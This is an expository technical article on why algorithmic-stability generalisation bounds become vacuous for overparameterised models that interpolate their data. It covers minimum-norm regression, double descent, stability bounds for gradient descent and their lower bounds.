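# Why stability-based generalisation bounds can be vacuous for overparameterised models that interpolate their data

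## Overparameterised regression, interpolation and what makes a bound vacuous

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model will do on new data than on its training data. One way to prove such a bound is through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the model's losses change when one training example is replaced and the model is retrained. If they hardly change, the fit cannot depend much on any one example, which limits how much of the training set the model can have memorised. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff gave the idea its standard form in 2002, and from 2015 researchers applied it to gradient descent, the family of algorithms used to train neural networks.

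Many models that have more parameters than training examples and fit every example exactly still predict well, yet their stability bounds are often vacuous, meaning true but useless. People care about this problem because of neural networks, but linear regression already shows most of the difficulty, and there one can do the calculations by hand.

### Risks and gaps

Take n training examples (x_i, y_i), independent draws from one distribution, and a model f that predicts f(x) for the input x. Its training risk is the average squared loss on the examples it learned from,

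R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²,

and its population risk is the expected loss on a fresh draw, R(f) = E (f(x) − y)². The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f). Suppose also that each label is a true function of the input plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². Then no predictor can have a population risk below σ², and the excess risk is what remains above that floor, R(f) − σ².

For example, let x be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let y = x + ε, where the noise ε is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal chance, so that σ² = 0.04. Suppose the two training examples are (1, 1.2) and (−1, −1.2). The line f(x) = 1.2x passes through both, so its training risk is 0. On a fresh example its error is 0.2x − ε, with mean square 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The gap is therefore 0.08 and the excess risk is 0.04. A model that always predicts 0 has training risk 1.44 and population risk 1.04, so its gap is smaller, at −0.40,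 even though its excess risk is much larger, at 1.

Stability arguments control the gap between training risk and risk on new data. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) points out that, for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch per step, a small gap does not give a small error on new data unless the algorithm also reaches a small training risk in the steps available to it.

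### More features than examples

In linear regression on features, a fixed map φ turns each input into a vector of p numbers, and the model is f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw for a parameter vector w. Stack the vectors φ(x_i)ᵀ as the rows of an n × p matrix X and the labels as a vector y. The model interpolates the data, or fits it exactly, when Xw = y. It is overparameterised when p > n. If the rows of X are then linearly independent, Xw = y has a solution for any labels. It has infinitely many, because adding any v with Xv = 0 to a solution leaves the training predictions unchanged, and these vectors v form a space of dimension p − n.

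With one example, features (1, 2) and label 5, the vectors (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all fit exactly. On a new input with features (1, 0) they predict 5, 0 and 1. Zero training risk therefore leaves the predictions on new data almost entirely open, and the training algorithm settles the matter. Gradient descent from w = 0 picks one particular solution, and the proof takes three lines:

1. The gradient of the training risk is (2/n)Xᵀ(Xw − y), a combination of the rows of X, so every iterate has the form w_t = Xᵀa_t for some vector a_t of length n.
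2. Write K = XXᵀ for the kernel matrix, with eigenvalues μ_1 ≥ … ≥ μ_n > 0. Each step multiplies the residual y − Xw_t by I − (2η/n)K, which shrinks it to zero for any step size η below n/μ_1.
3. The limit thus satisfies both w = Xᵀa and Xw = y, hence Ka = y and w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

This w is the minimum-norm interpolator. Any other exact fit is w + v with Xv = 0. Since v is orthogonal to the rows of X, the squared length of w + v is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². In the one-example case the formula gives (1, 2). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) states the result for gradient descent, and *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) derives the same equation Ka = y for stochastic gradient descent.

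The solution can generalise well. Zhang and colleagues solved Ka = y without regularisation on the MNIST images of handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. Small norm is only part of the explanation, though, because when they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

### The interpolation threshold and double descent

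At p = n the matrix X is square and there is exactly one exact fit. This is the interpolation threshold, and it is usually the worst place to be. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, computed the expected population risk exactly for a simple case. The inputs have D independent standard Gaussian features, the true parameter vector is w*, and the model uses p of the features chosen at random. For p ≥ n + 2 the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is

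(p/D)‖w*‖²(1 − n/p) + ((1 − p/D)‖w*‖² + σ²)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

The first term is the part of the signal that n examples cannot reveal. The second is noise, with the omitted features counted as noise too, times an amplification factor. For p ≤ n − 2 only a noise term remains, with the factor 1 + p/(n − p − 1). Their plotted case has n = 40, D = 100, ‖w*‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, for which the formulas give these expected values:

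| p | Training risk | Population risk | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.72 | 1.30 | 1.68 |
| 38 | 0.03 | 25.74 | 25.71 | 25.70 |
| 42 | 0 | 25.44 | 25.44 | 25.40 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The expected risk is infinite for p from 39 to 41. Past the threshold, the training risk stays at zero while the population risk drops from over 25 to 0.67, the lowest value in the table.

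The peak comes from small eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K. The noise in the labels contributes Xᵀ K⁻¹ε to the fitted parameters, and the expected squared length of this term is σ² Σ_i 1/μ_i, where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of K. Near p = n the smallest eigenvalue tends to lie close to zero, so the sum is very large. Each extra feature adds a positive semidefinite matrix to K, which can raise the eigenvalues but never lower them, so the fitted noise shrinks. The predictor still passes through every noisy label, but with much smaller parameters. An excess risk of 0.63 is still poor, and the excess risk does not go to zero when the features have equal variance, as they do here. Benign overfitting, where the excess risk does go to zero despite noisy labels, needs features of very unequal variance.

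In the textbook picture, risk is a U-shaped function of model size: it falls as the model becomes flexible enough to capture the signal, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, risk peaks at the interpolation threshold and falls again beyond it. (The table doesn't show the first fall because, below the threshold, adding one of these weak features does not lower the risk.) Belkin, Hsu and colleagues brought double descent to wide attention in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, published in a journal in 2019). They fitted random Fourier features, in effect a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, to 10,000 MNIST images. Test risk peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below its lowest value before the peak. They found the same shape for small neural networks and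 for ensembles of decision trees.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the double descent curve back to Vallet and colleagues, who saw it in 1989 in experiments with minimum-norm regression on artificial data, and to a theoretical result by Opper and colleagues in 1990. Duin plotted similar curves on real data in 2000. Belkin and colleagues had suggested that most people missed the curve because classical statistics usually fixed a small set of features in advance, and because regularisation, where people used it, flattens the peak.

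*The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) proves that with random nonlinear features, the peak in test error survives even when the labels contain no noise. It also proves that when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the lowest test error comes from interpolating models with far more parameters than examples. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) obtains the same curve from an ordinary polynomial fit in the Legendre basis. For deep networks the evidence remains mostly experimental, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory as elusive.

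### Why counting parameters fails

Older generalisation bounds depend on the size of the whole class of functions a model can represent. A common measure of this size is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of parameters, so the resulting bounds are uninformative unless there are at least as many training examples as parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) describes a modest network trained to separate two groups of MNIST digits. The network had 471,000 parameters and 55,000 training images, and the best available upper bound on its VC dimension was 26 million, but its test error was 1.8%.

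An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that sharper mathematics cannot make a whole family of generalisation bounds informative for a network that interpolates its data. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters, without regularisation, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. It fitted the training set perfectly and classified 85.75% of new images correctly. Then they replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It again fitted the training set perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about chance. A bound that depends only on the function class, the number of examples and the training error takes the same value in both runs. To hold for the random labels, it must allow an error of about 90%, so it gives no information about the error with the real ones.

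In the regression example too, the risk fell by a factor of 38 as p rose from 42 to 100. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), argue that p is the wrong measure of complexity once it exceeds n. They prove that the minimum-norm interpolator is the same predictor as ordinary least squares on n directions extracted from the p features. The number of fitted dimensions stops at n, and further features only improve the directions. By changing when they switched between the two ways of adding parameters, they moved the peak in the MNIST experiment away from p = n. On this reading, double descent is consistent with the classical trade-off between fit and complexity, but the raw parameter count is a poor measure of complexity.

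Stability looked promising for overparameterised models because its definition contains no parameter count or function class. An algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and for any test point z, the loss at z of the model trained on S exceeds that of the model trained on S′ by at most ε. The expected generalisation gap is then at most ε. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used this to bound the gap of stochastic gradient descent in terms of the number of examples, the number and size of the steps, and the smoothness and steepness of the loss. They stressed that their results hold for models with many parameters and no explicit regulariser. However, the bound can still depend indirectly on the parameter count, because in regression the steepness of the loss depends on the length of φ(x), which often grows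 with p.

### Two ways for a bound to be vacuous

A bound is numerically vacuous when its value is no better than what one knows without any theorem. A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy computed a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a randomly perturbed version of the trained network. The bound was 1.352 for a network trained on random labels and 0.161 for the same architecture trained on the true labels, where the perturbed network's measured test error was about 0.034. The second bound is nearly five times the test error, but it is not vacuous, because guessing would give an error of 0.5. Squared loss has no upper limit, so a bound on it has to be compared with the risk of a trivial predictor. In the regression table, that is the risk of always predicting 0, which is 1.04.

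A bound is asymptotically vacuous when the quantity it bounds shrinks as the number of examples n grows but the bound does not. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, prove that this happens to a broad class of bounds for the minimum-norm interpolator. The class contains every valid bound that depends only on the fitted model, n and the confidence level, and that meets one mild condition. For some natural data distributions, any such bound stays above a positive constant while the excess risk goes to zero.

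A bound can be numerically vacuous at a given sample size n and still go to zero as n grows. For example, a bound of 1000/√n on an error rate is above 3 at n = 100,000, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A bound that equals 0.2 for every n is much tighter at that sample size, but it doesn't explain why more data helps.

Which quantity the bound concerns matters just as much. The definitions give

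excess risk = gap + training risk − σ²,

and for an interpolating model the training risk is zero, so the gap equals σ² plus the excess risk. On noisy data the gap of an interpolating model can never fall below σ², however well it predicts. A gap bound that levels off at a constant may therefore be perfectly accurate. The difficulty comes when one wants to conclude something about the excess risk. Say σ² = 0.04 and the true excess risk is 0.001, so that the gap is 0.041. A gap bound that is correct to within a factor of two could be as high as 0.082, and it would then guarantee only that the excess risk is below 0.042, which is 42 times the truth. As n grows and the excess risk vanishes, the guarantee stays stuck near 0.04. Learning theorists usually treat a factor of two as harmless. With noise-free labels it is, since the gap and the excess risk then coincide and any constant multiple of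 the gap still goes to zero. With noisy labels and exact fitting, a stability bound has to get the constant right.

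## How stability gives a generalisation bound for gradient descent

The expected generalisation gap equals a measure of the algorithm's stability, namely the average increase in loss on a training example when the algorithm trains on a different example in its place. This holds for any algorithm and any model, but we can rarely compute the measure, so usable bounds replace it with larger quantities. For gradient descent, deriving these bounds mainly involves comparing two training runs whose data differ in a single example.

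### Definitions

Let ℓ(w; z) be the loss of a parameter vector w on an example z = (x, y). In regression on features, this loss is (φ(x)ᵀw − y)². Let S = (z_1, …, z_n) be the training set and A(S) the parameters that the algorithm A learns from it. Let z_i′ be another independent draw from the data distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with z_i replaced by z_i′. E_A is the expectation over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order in which it visits the examples.

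- Uniform stability is, as before, the worst case: the supremum of E_A[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] over test points z and datasets S and S′ that differ in one example. The data distribution does not enter.
- On-average stability is E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z_i) − ℓ(A(S); z_i)], averaged over the datasets, the algorithm's random choices and the position i.
- Parameter stability is the supremum of E_A‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ over all datasets that differ in one example. The loss does not enter, except through the training itself.

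*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced uniform stability. Some papers define it by deleting a training example instead of replacing one, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) does. Switching from deletion to replacement at most doubles the stability bound, because two datasets that differ in one example become identical once that example is deleted from both. Parameter stability is also called uniform argument stability.

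On-average stability tests the model on the example that was replaced, which detects memorisation that an independent test point can miss. Suppose an algorithm stores its training labels and predicts 0 for every other input. If inputs almost never repeat, replacing one training example almost never changes the loss at an independent test point, even though the model has learned nothing. But at the removed example, the squared loss rises from 0 to y², where y is that example's label.

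### The replace-one identity

The proof needs only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

1. The expected training risk is (1/n) Σ_i E ℓ(A(S); z_i).
2. The parameters A(S) do not depend on z_i′, so z_i′ serves as a fresh test point. The expected population risk is therefore E ℓ(A(S); z_i′), whichever i one picks.
3. Since z_i and z_i′ have the same distribution and are independent of everything else, exchanging their names leaves every expectation as it was. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾, so the expected population risk also equals E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z_i).
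4. Subtracting the expected training risk gives

E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z_i) − ℓ(A(S); z_i)].

The right-hand side is the on-average stability, which therefore equals the expected gap. For a model that interpolates its data, the loss ℓ(A(S); z_i) is zero, so the gap is the expected loss on an example outside its training set.

Everything after this point makes the number larger. An average over datasets and test points cannot exceed the worst case, so the expected gap is at most the uniform stability. If the loss is also L-Lipschitz in the parameters, meaning that |ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w′; z)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for every z, then the uniform stability is at most L times the parameter stability. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, write the whole chain as

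expected gap ≤ uniform stability ≤ L × parameter stability.

In the earlier example, x is +1 or −1 and y is x plus noise of +0.2 or −0.2, with all four combinations equally likely. We fit f(x) = wx to two training examples by least squares. Because x² = 1, the loss on an example is (w − u)², where u = xy is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal chance. The fitted w is the average of the two training values of u.

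| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected training risk | 0.02 |
| Expected population risk | 0.06 |
| Expected gap, equal to on-average stability | 0.04 |
| Largest change at the replaced example, over all datasets | 0.12 |
| Uniform stability | 0.12 |
| L × parameter stability | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

The worst change occurs when the training values go from (0.8, 1.2) to (0.8, 0.8). The fitted w moves from 1 to 0.8, and the loss on an example with u = 1.2 rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Such a pair is not rare here, but the average also includes replacements that change nothing, which the supremum ignores. Taking the supremum over test points adds no further looseness in this problem because u has only two possible values. In a model with many parameters, the worst test point can be an input unlike anything in the data. The Lipschitz step then counts the parameters' movement in every direction, although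 the prediction at x depends only on the movement along φ(x).

The excess risk in this example is 0.02. With the uniform stability in place of the gap, the guarantee is 0.10.

### Ridge regression

Bousquet and Elisseeff's main examples were regularised methods, and ridge regression shows why regularisation produces stability. Ridge minimises F_S, the training risk on S plus a penalty λ‖w‖². Let w and w′ be the minimisers of F_S and F_S′. The penalty gives the objective a minimum curvature, so F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ λ‖w − w′‖², and likewise F_S′(w) − F_S′(w′) ≥ λ‖w − w′‖². When the two inequalities are added, the penalties and the n − 1 shared examples cancel on the left, leaving four loss terms with a factor 1/n that total at most 2L‖w − w′‖/n. Hence 2λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ 2L‖w − w′‖/n, which gives ‖w − w′‖ ≤ L/(λn) and a uniform stability of at most L²/(λn). With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 1000, this bound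 is 0.1.

No finite constant L works for the squared loss over all w, because its slope, 2|φ(x)ᵀw − y|·‖φ(x)‖, can grow without limit as w grows. The penalty keeps the minimiser within a bounded region. If |y| ≤ Y, the objective at w = 0 is at most Y², so the minimiser satisfies ‖w‖ ≤ Y/√λ, and L need only hold inside that ball. As λ goes to zero, the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm interpolator, the ball grows without limit, and so does L²/(λn).

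### From the average to a single training set

The identity holds on average over training sets, but a model is trained on just one. To get a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, learning theorists assume that the loss lies between 0 and some M. Let ε be the uniform stability. Replacing one example changes the generalisation gap by at most 2ε + M/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff applied a standard concentration inequality, which multiplies this change by about √n. The resulting bound is useless when ε is about 1/√n, because √n·ε then does not shrink as n grows.

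The improvements took more than twenty years. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) replaced √n·ε with √(εM). *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) made the bound linear in ε, apart from logarithms. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shortened the proof and removed one of the logarithmic terms. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the last factor of log n. The table evaluates each bound for n = 10,000, M = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

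| Bound | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (√n·ε + M/√n)·√log(1/δ) | 2.17 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | (√(εM) + M/√n)·√log(1/δ) | 0.24 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε·log n·log(n/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | 1.29 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | ε·log n·log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.45 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε·log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.07 |

The 2019 bound has a better rate than the 2018 bound but is larger at this sample size, because its logarithmic factors are large. Bousquet and colleagues make the same point when they argue against discarding the older bound.

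Up to a small error, n times the generalisation gap is a sum of n terms, one for each training example. The average product of two different terms is at most 4ε², so when ε is small, the terms are nearly uncorrelated and largely cancel. The 2002 argument is loose because it doesn't use this cancellation. Its bound would be the same even if the fluctuating parts of all n terms were identical.

With proven constants, the bound is weaker. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the k-th moment of the gap by 33kε + M√(2k/n). Combining this with Markov's inequality at k = log(1/δ) bounds the gap by 4.2 for the values in the table, which is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1. At n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, this method gives a non-vacuous bound only when ε is below about 0.002.

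The order of the bound cannot improve without new assumptions. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed a stable learner whose gap is of order ε + M/√n with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, then constructed one whose gap matches the 2026 upper bound, up to constants, at every confidence level down to δ of order e^(−cn) for a constant c. This learner is artificial, and its number of features typically grows exponentially in n, but it rules out a sharper theorem that uses only ε and M. Dewasurendra concludes that a better guarantee for a particular training algorithm has to use something more, such as curvature or the data distribution.

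An interpolating model's generalisation gap cannot go to zero on noisy data, so Bousquet and colleagues suggest comparing its population risk with its leave-one-out error instead of its training error. The leave-one-out error is the average loss on a training example when the model is trained on all the others. The nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the label of the closest training input, interpolates its data and has had a meaningful guarantee of this kind since 1979.

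### Following two training runs

What remains is to find ε for gradient descent. Hardt and colleagues consider stochastic gradient descent, which at step t picks an index i_t at random and sets

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇ℓ(w_t; z_{i_t}).

Suppose we run this on S and on S′ from the same starting point and with the same indices. Let d_t be the distance ‖w_t − w_t′‖ between the two runs, so d_0 = 0. Multiplying a bound on the average of d_T by L gives a bound on the uniform stability.

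We assume throughout that the loss is L-Lipschitz, so every gradient ∇ℓ(w; z) has length at most L. We also assume that it is β-smooth, so the gradient changes by at most β‖u − v‖ between any two parameter vectors u and v. For the squared loss, β is the largest value of 2‖φ(x)‖², and a finite L exists only if the parameters stay in a bounded region.

For convex losses, add the condition η_t ≤ 2/β. The argument then runs as follows.

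1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick the same example. Let g be the difference between the two gradients on it. Convexity and smoothness together give g·(w_t − w_t′) ≥ ‖g‖²/β. The squared distance after the step is thus at most d_t² − η_t(2/β − η_t)‖g‖², which is no more than d_t². A shared step never pushes the runs apart.
2. With probability 1/n, the runs pick the example in which S and S′ differ. Each run then moves by at most η_tL, in whatever direction, so the distance grows by at most 2η_tL.
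3. On average, therefore, E d_{t+1} ≤ E d_t + 2η_tL/n. Summing over the steps gives E d_T ≤ (2L/n) Σ_t η_t.
4. Multiplying by L gives the bound on uniform stability, 2L² Σ_t η_t/n.

Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all n examples at every step, has the same bound. The average gradients on the two datasets differ by at most 2L/n at any given point, so the distance between the two runs grows by at most 2ηL/n at every step, rather than only on average.

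With L = 1, n = 1000, a constant step size η = 0.1, and β at most 20 so that this step size is allowed, the bound is 2L²ηT/n = T/5000. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous from step 5,000 on, which is after five passes through the data. More data doesn't help by itself, because after K passes T = Kn and the bound is 2L²ηK, which doesn't depend on n. With the same L and η, it reaches 1 after five passes for any n.

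The sum of the step sizes matters here, and not the number of steps. Hardt and colleagues use this to give a guarantee for long training with small steps. They average the parameters over the run, which roughly halves the stability bound, and choose the step size that best balances stability against progress on the training risk. If D is the distance from the starting point to a minimiser of the training risk, the expected population risk then exceeds the expected minimum training risk by at most

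(DL/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T).

For D = L = 1, n = 1000 and T = 5000, the bound is 0.047. The step size that achieves it is about 0.0043, so the step sizes add up to 21, compared with 500 for a constant step size of 0.1. Their sum stays below about 22 however large T becomes. The guarantee therefore covers a long run only if the parameters don't move far, and it doesn't establish whether such a run can reach interpolation.

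### Strongly convex and non-convex losses

Some losses pull the runs back together. Suppose that every ℓ(·; z) is γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as (γ/2)‖w‖² in every direction. Hardt and colleagues keep the parameters inside a bounded convex set by projecting back onto it after each step, take L to be the largest gradient on that set, and use a constant step size η ≤ 1/β. A step on a shared example now shrinks the distance by a factor of at most 1 − ηγ, and the recursion becomes

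E d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηγ) E d_t + 2ηL/n.

The average distance never exceeds 2L/(γn), the point where the growth term and the shrinkage balance, so the stability bound is 2L²/(γn) for any number of steps. A ridge penalty λ‖w‖² gives γ = 2λ, so the bound becomes L²/(λn), which has the same form as the bound for the exact ridge solution. *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (Li and Daescu, 2026) extends this kind of bound to Nesterov's accelerated gradient method.

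Unregularised regression with more features than examples has no such curvature. The loss on one example curves only along φ(x), and the training risk is flat in at least p − n directions, so γ is zero and the bound that grows with training time applies.

Without convexity, even a step on a shared example can increase the distance between the runs by a factor of up to 1 + η_tβ, so with a constant step size the distance can grow exponentially. Hardt and colleagues obtain a better bound by also assuming that the loss lies in [0, 1] and that the step sizes do not increase and satisfy η_t ≤ c/t for some constant c.

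1. The runs stay identical until the algorithm first picks the differing example. The chance that it does so within t_0 steps is at most t_0/n. In that event, count the difference in loss as 1, the most it can be.
2. Otherwise the distance is zero at step t_0, and afterwards it grows according to E d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + cβ/t) E d_t + 2cL/(tn). The product of the factors from t to T is at most (T/t)^(βc), and summing gives an average distance of at most (2L/(β(n − 1)))·(T/t_0)^(βc).
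3. The stability is therefore at most t_0/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1)))·(T/t_0)^(βc). Choosing t_0 to make this as small as possible gives

((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

With β = c = L = 1 and n = 1000, the bound reaches 1 after about 125,000 steps. The step sizes over that run sum to only about 12, whereas a constant step size of 0.1 would give a sum of 12,500. The bound is also sensitive to smoothness. If β is 10 instead of 1, it reaches 1 after about 1,700 steps, less than two passes through the data.

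### How tight the bounds are

A bound that grows with training time might reflect a lazy proof. In 2022 a different group of authors from the one behind the random-label experiment settled most of this question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stability of SGD*, constructed losses and pairs of datasets on which the runs really do separate. For a quadratic loss, when the change from x_i to x_i′ lies along a direction of curvature κ and both inputs are orthogonal to all the other training inputs, the average distance between the runs follows the recursion

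E d_{t+1} = (1 − η_tκ) E d_t + (η_t/n)‖x_i − x_i′‖

exactly. If κ is near zero, nothing brings the runs back together, and every step adds its full share. Since a quadratic is not Lipschitz, they replace it by a straight line beyond a certain distance. Their results for stochastic gradient descent are these, where a is a small constant:

| Loss | Step size | Upper bound on uniform stability | Lower bound for some loss and data |
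|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | η_t | 2L² Σ η_t/n | L Σ η_t/(2n) |
| γ-strongly convex | constant | 2L²/(γn) | 1/(16γn) |
| Non-convex, T > n | about a/(βt) | 16L² T^a/n^(1+a) | T^a/(6n^(1+a)) |
| Non-convex, T > n | about a/β, constant | exponential in T | e^(aT/2)/n² |

In the convex case with L = 1, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 4. For the numbers used above, some convex loss has a uniform stability of at least 0.25 after 5,000 steps, where the upper bound is 1. The new non-convex upper bound in the table is of lower order than the one by Hardt and colleagues when T is larger than n but not enormously so, because it uses a more careful choice of t_0. With a constant step size, though, exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions about the loss or the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their orthogonal inputs are a corner case, and they derive smaller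 data-dependent bounds for better-behaved data.

Their lower bounds are on uniform stability, which is a worst case over datasets, so a large value doesn't force a large generalisation gap. For some problems, however, the gap is as large as the bound suggests. Shin and Park's survey of known results includes a smooth convex example, due to Nikolakakis and colleagues, in which the gap of full-batch gradient descent is at least of order ηT/n.

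In experiments on image and language data, Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew more slowly than linearly in the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and the researchers called their bounds pessimistic. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, as the convex bound would predict, and the gap tended to rise and fall with the distance between the parameters.

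Smoothness turns out to be essential to all of this. Many common losses have kinks, among them the hinge loss of support vector machines, and at a kink two nearby parameter vectors can have very different gradients. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, followed the squared distance for full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size and found

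d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² + 4L²η² + 4ηL d_t/n.

The middle term is new. It doesn't depend on n and arises at every step, even when both runs use the same examples. The resulting bound on parameter stability is 4L(η√T + ηT/n). With L = 1 and η = 0.1, the term 4Lη√T exceeds 1 after seven steps, for any n.

The term η√T is unavoidable when the number of parameters is at least the smaller of T and 1/η², so for η = 0.1, 100 parameters are enough. Bassily and colleagues prove this with a loss that is the maximum of several linear functions, plus a slight slope that only one training example adds. Both runs start at the kink where the linear functions meet. The run without that example stays there. In the other run, the slope moves the parameters off the kink and onto a path where every step is at right angles to the current position, so T steps of length η carry them a distance of about η√T.

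The usual step size for one pass, proportional to 1/√n, makes this term a constant and the bound vacuous. Bassily and colleagues recover the optimal rate of 1/√n for the excess risk by taking much smaller steps, proportional to n^(−3/2), and about n² of them. Their lower bound is on the distance between parameters, so it doesn't show whether the generalisation gap is ever that large.

### Where uniform stability and the gap provably differ

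Shin and Park settle that question for gradient descent in fixed-point arithmetic, a different departure from the smooth setting. Every parameter is a multiple of some spacing Δ, and each update is rounded to the nearest multiple. Their example has one parameter w, examples z that are 0 or 1, and the loss −Lzw. The gradient of the training risk is then −L times the fraction of ones in the data. If η times this gradient is less than Δ/2 in size, the update rounds to zero and w never moves. If it is slightly more than Δ/2, w moves by Δ at every step.

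Suppose L = 1, η = 0.1, Δ = 0.1 and n = 1001, and gradient descent runs for 100 steps from w = 0. If the data contain 500 ones, each update is 0.04995, which rounds to 0. If they contain 501, each update is 0.05005, which rounds to 0.1. Changing a single example can therefore change the final w from 0 to 10 and the loss at z = 1 by 10. The uniform stability is 10 for any odd n, however large.

When zeros and ones are equally likely, the gap for a final parameter w is w times the amount by which the fraction of ones exceeds one half. This is 0 when the ones are in the minority and 10 times the excess when they are in the majority. The expected gap is therefore about 2/√n, which is 0.063 for n = 1001 and 0.0063 for n = 100,001. Uniform stability is determined by the datasets exactly on the threshold, even though random data land there only with probability of order 1/√n.

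Shin and Park prove the general version. For data with two possible values, the gap of this rounded gradient descent is at most 2ηL²T/√n, while for some loss the uniform stability is at least of order ΔLT, which does not depend on n. A more careful recursion or concentration inequality could not bring the stability bound down to the gap, because the bound becomes loose when the supremum over datasets replaces the average.

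Randomness in the algorithm can remove the difference. At each step, stochastic gradient descent with the same rounding picks the same example in both runs with probability 1 − 1/n. If the model has one parameter, the loss is convex and β-smooth, and η is below 2/β, these steps never increase the distance between the runs. The uniform stability is then at most (2ηL + Δ)LT/n, which goes to zero as n grows. With two or more parameters, rounding can push the runs apart even on shared examples, and the worst case grows like T²/n while T is below n.

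## A model that can fit any labels has the worst possible uniform stability

In the fixed-point example, uniform stability was large because of a few datasets that random sampling almost never produces. Interpolating models have a more severe form of this problem. If an algorithm fits its training examples exactly whatever their labels are, its uniform stability is as large as the loss allows, regardless of the number of examples or the training method.

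### One contrary label is enough

Assume that no two training examples share an input. With 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the proof takes three steps:

1. Train the algorithm on a dataset S′ and look at the model's prediction at some input x that S′ does not contain.
2. Pick a label y that disagrees with this prediction. The loss at (x, y) is 1.
3. Replace any example of S′ with (x, y) and retrain. The new model fits (x, y), so the loss there is 0.

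The two datasets differ in one example, and the loss at one test point changes by 1. The uniform stability is therefore 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate lies between 0 and 1.

If the algorithm is randomised, its prediction at x in step 1 is a probability distribution over the C classes. The least likely class has probability at most 1/C, so choosing it as the label makes the expected loss at least 1 − 1/C, or 0.9 for ten classes. For squared loss with labels between −M and M, the label is set to M if the prediction at x is negative or zero, and to −M otherwise. The loss is then at least M² before the replacement and 0 after it.

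Changing a label in place gives larger values. Let both datasets contain the input x, with label M in one and −M in the other. Each model fits its own label, so the squared loss at the test point (x, M) goes from 0 to 4M². Always predicting 0 guarantees a population risk of at most M² without any training, so the stability bound is at least four times as large as that guarantee. With 0–1 loss, the same construction gives exactly 1, even for a randomised algorithm.

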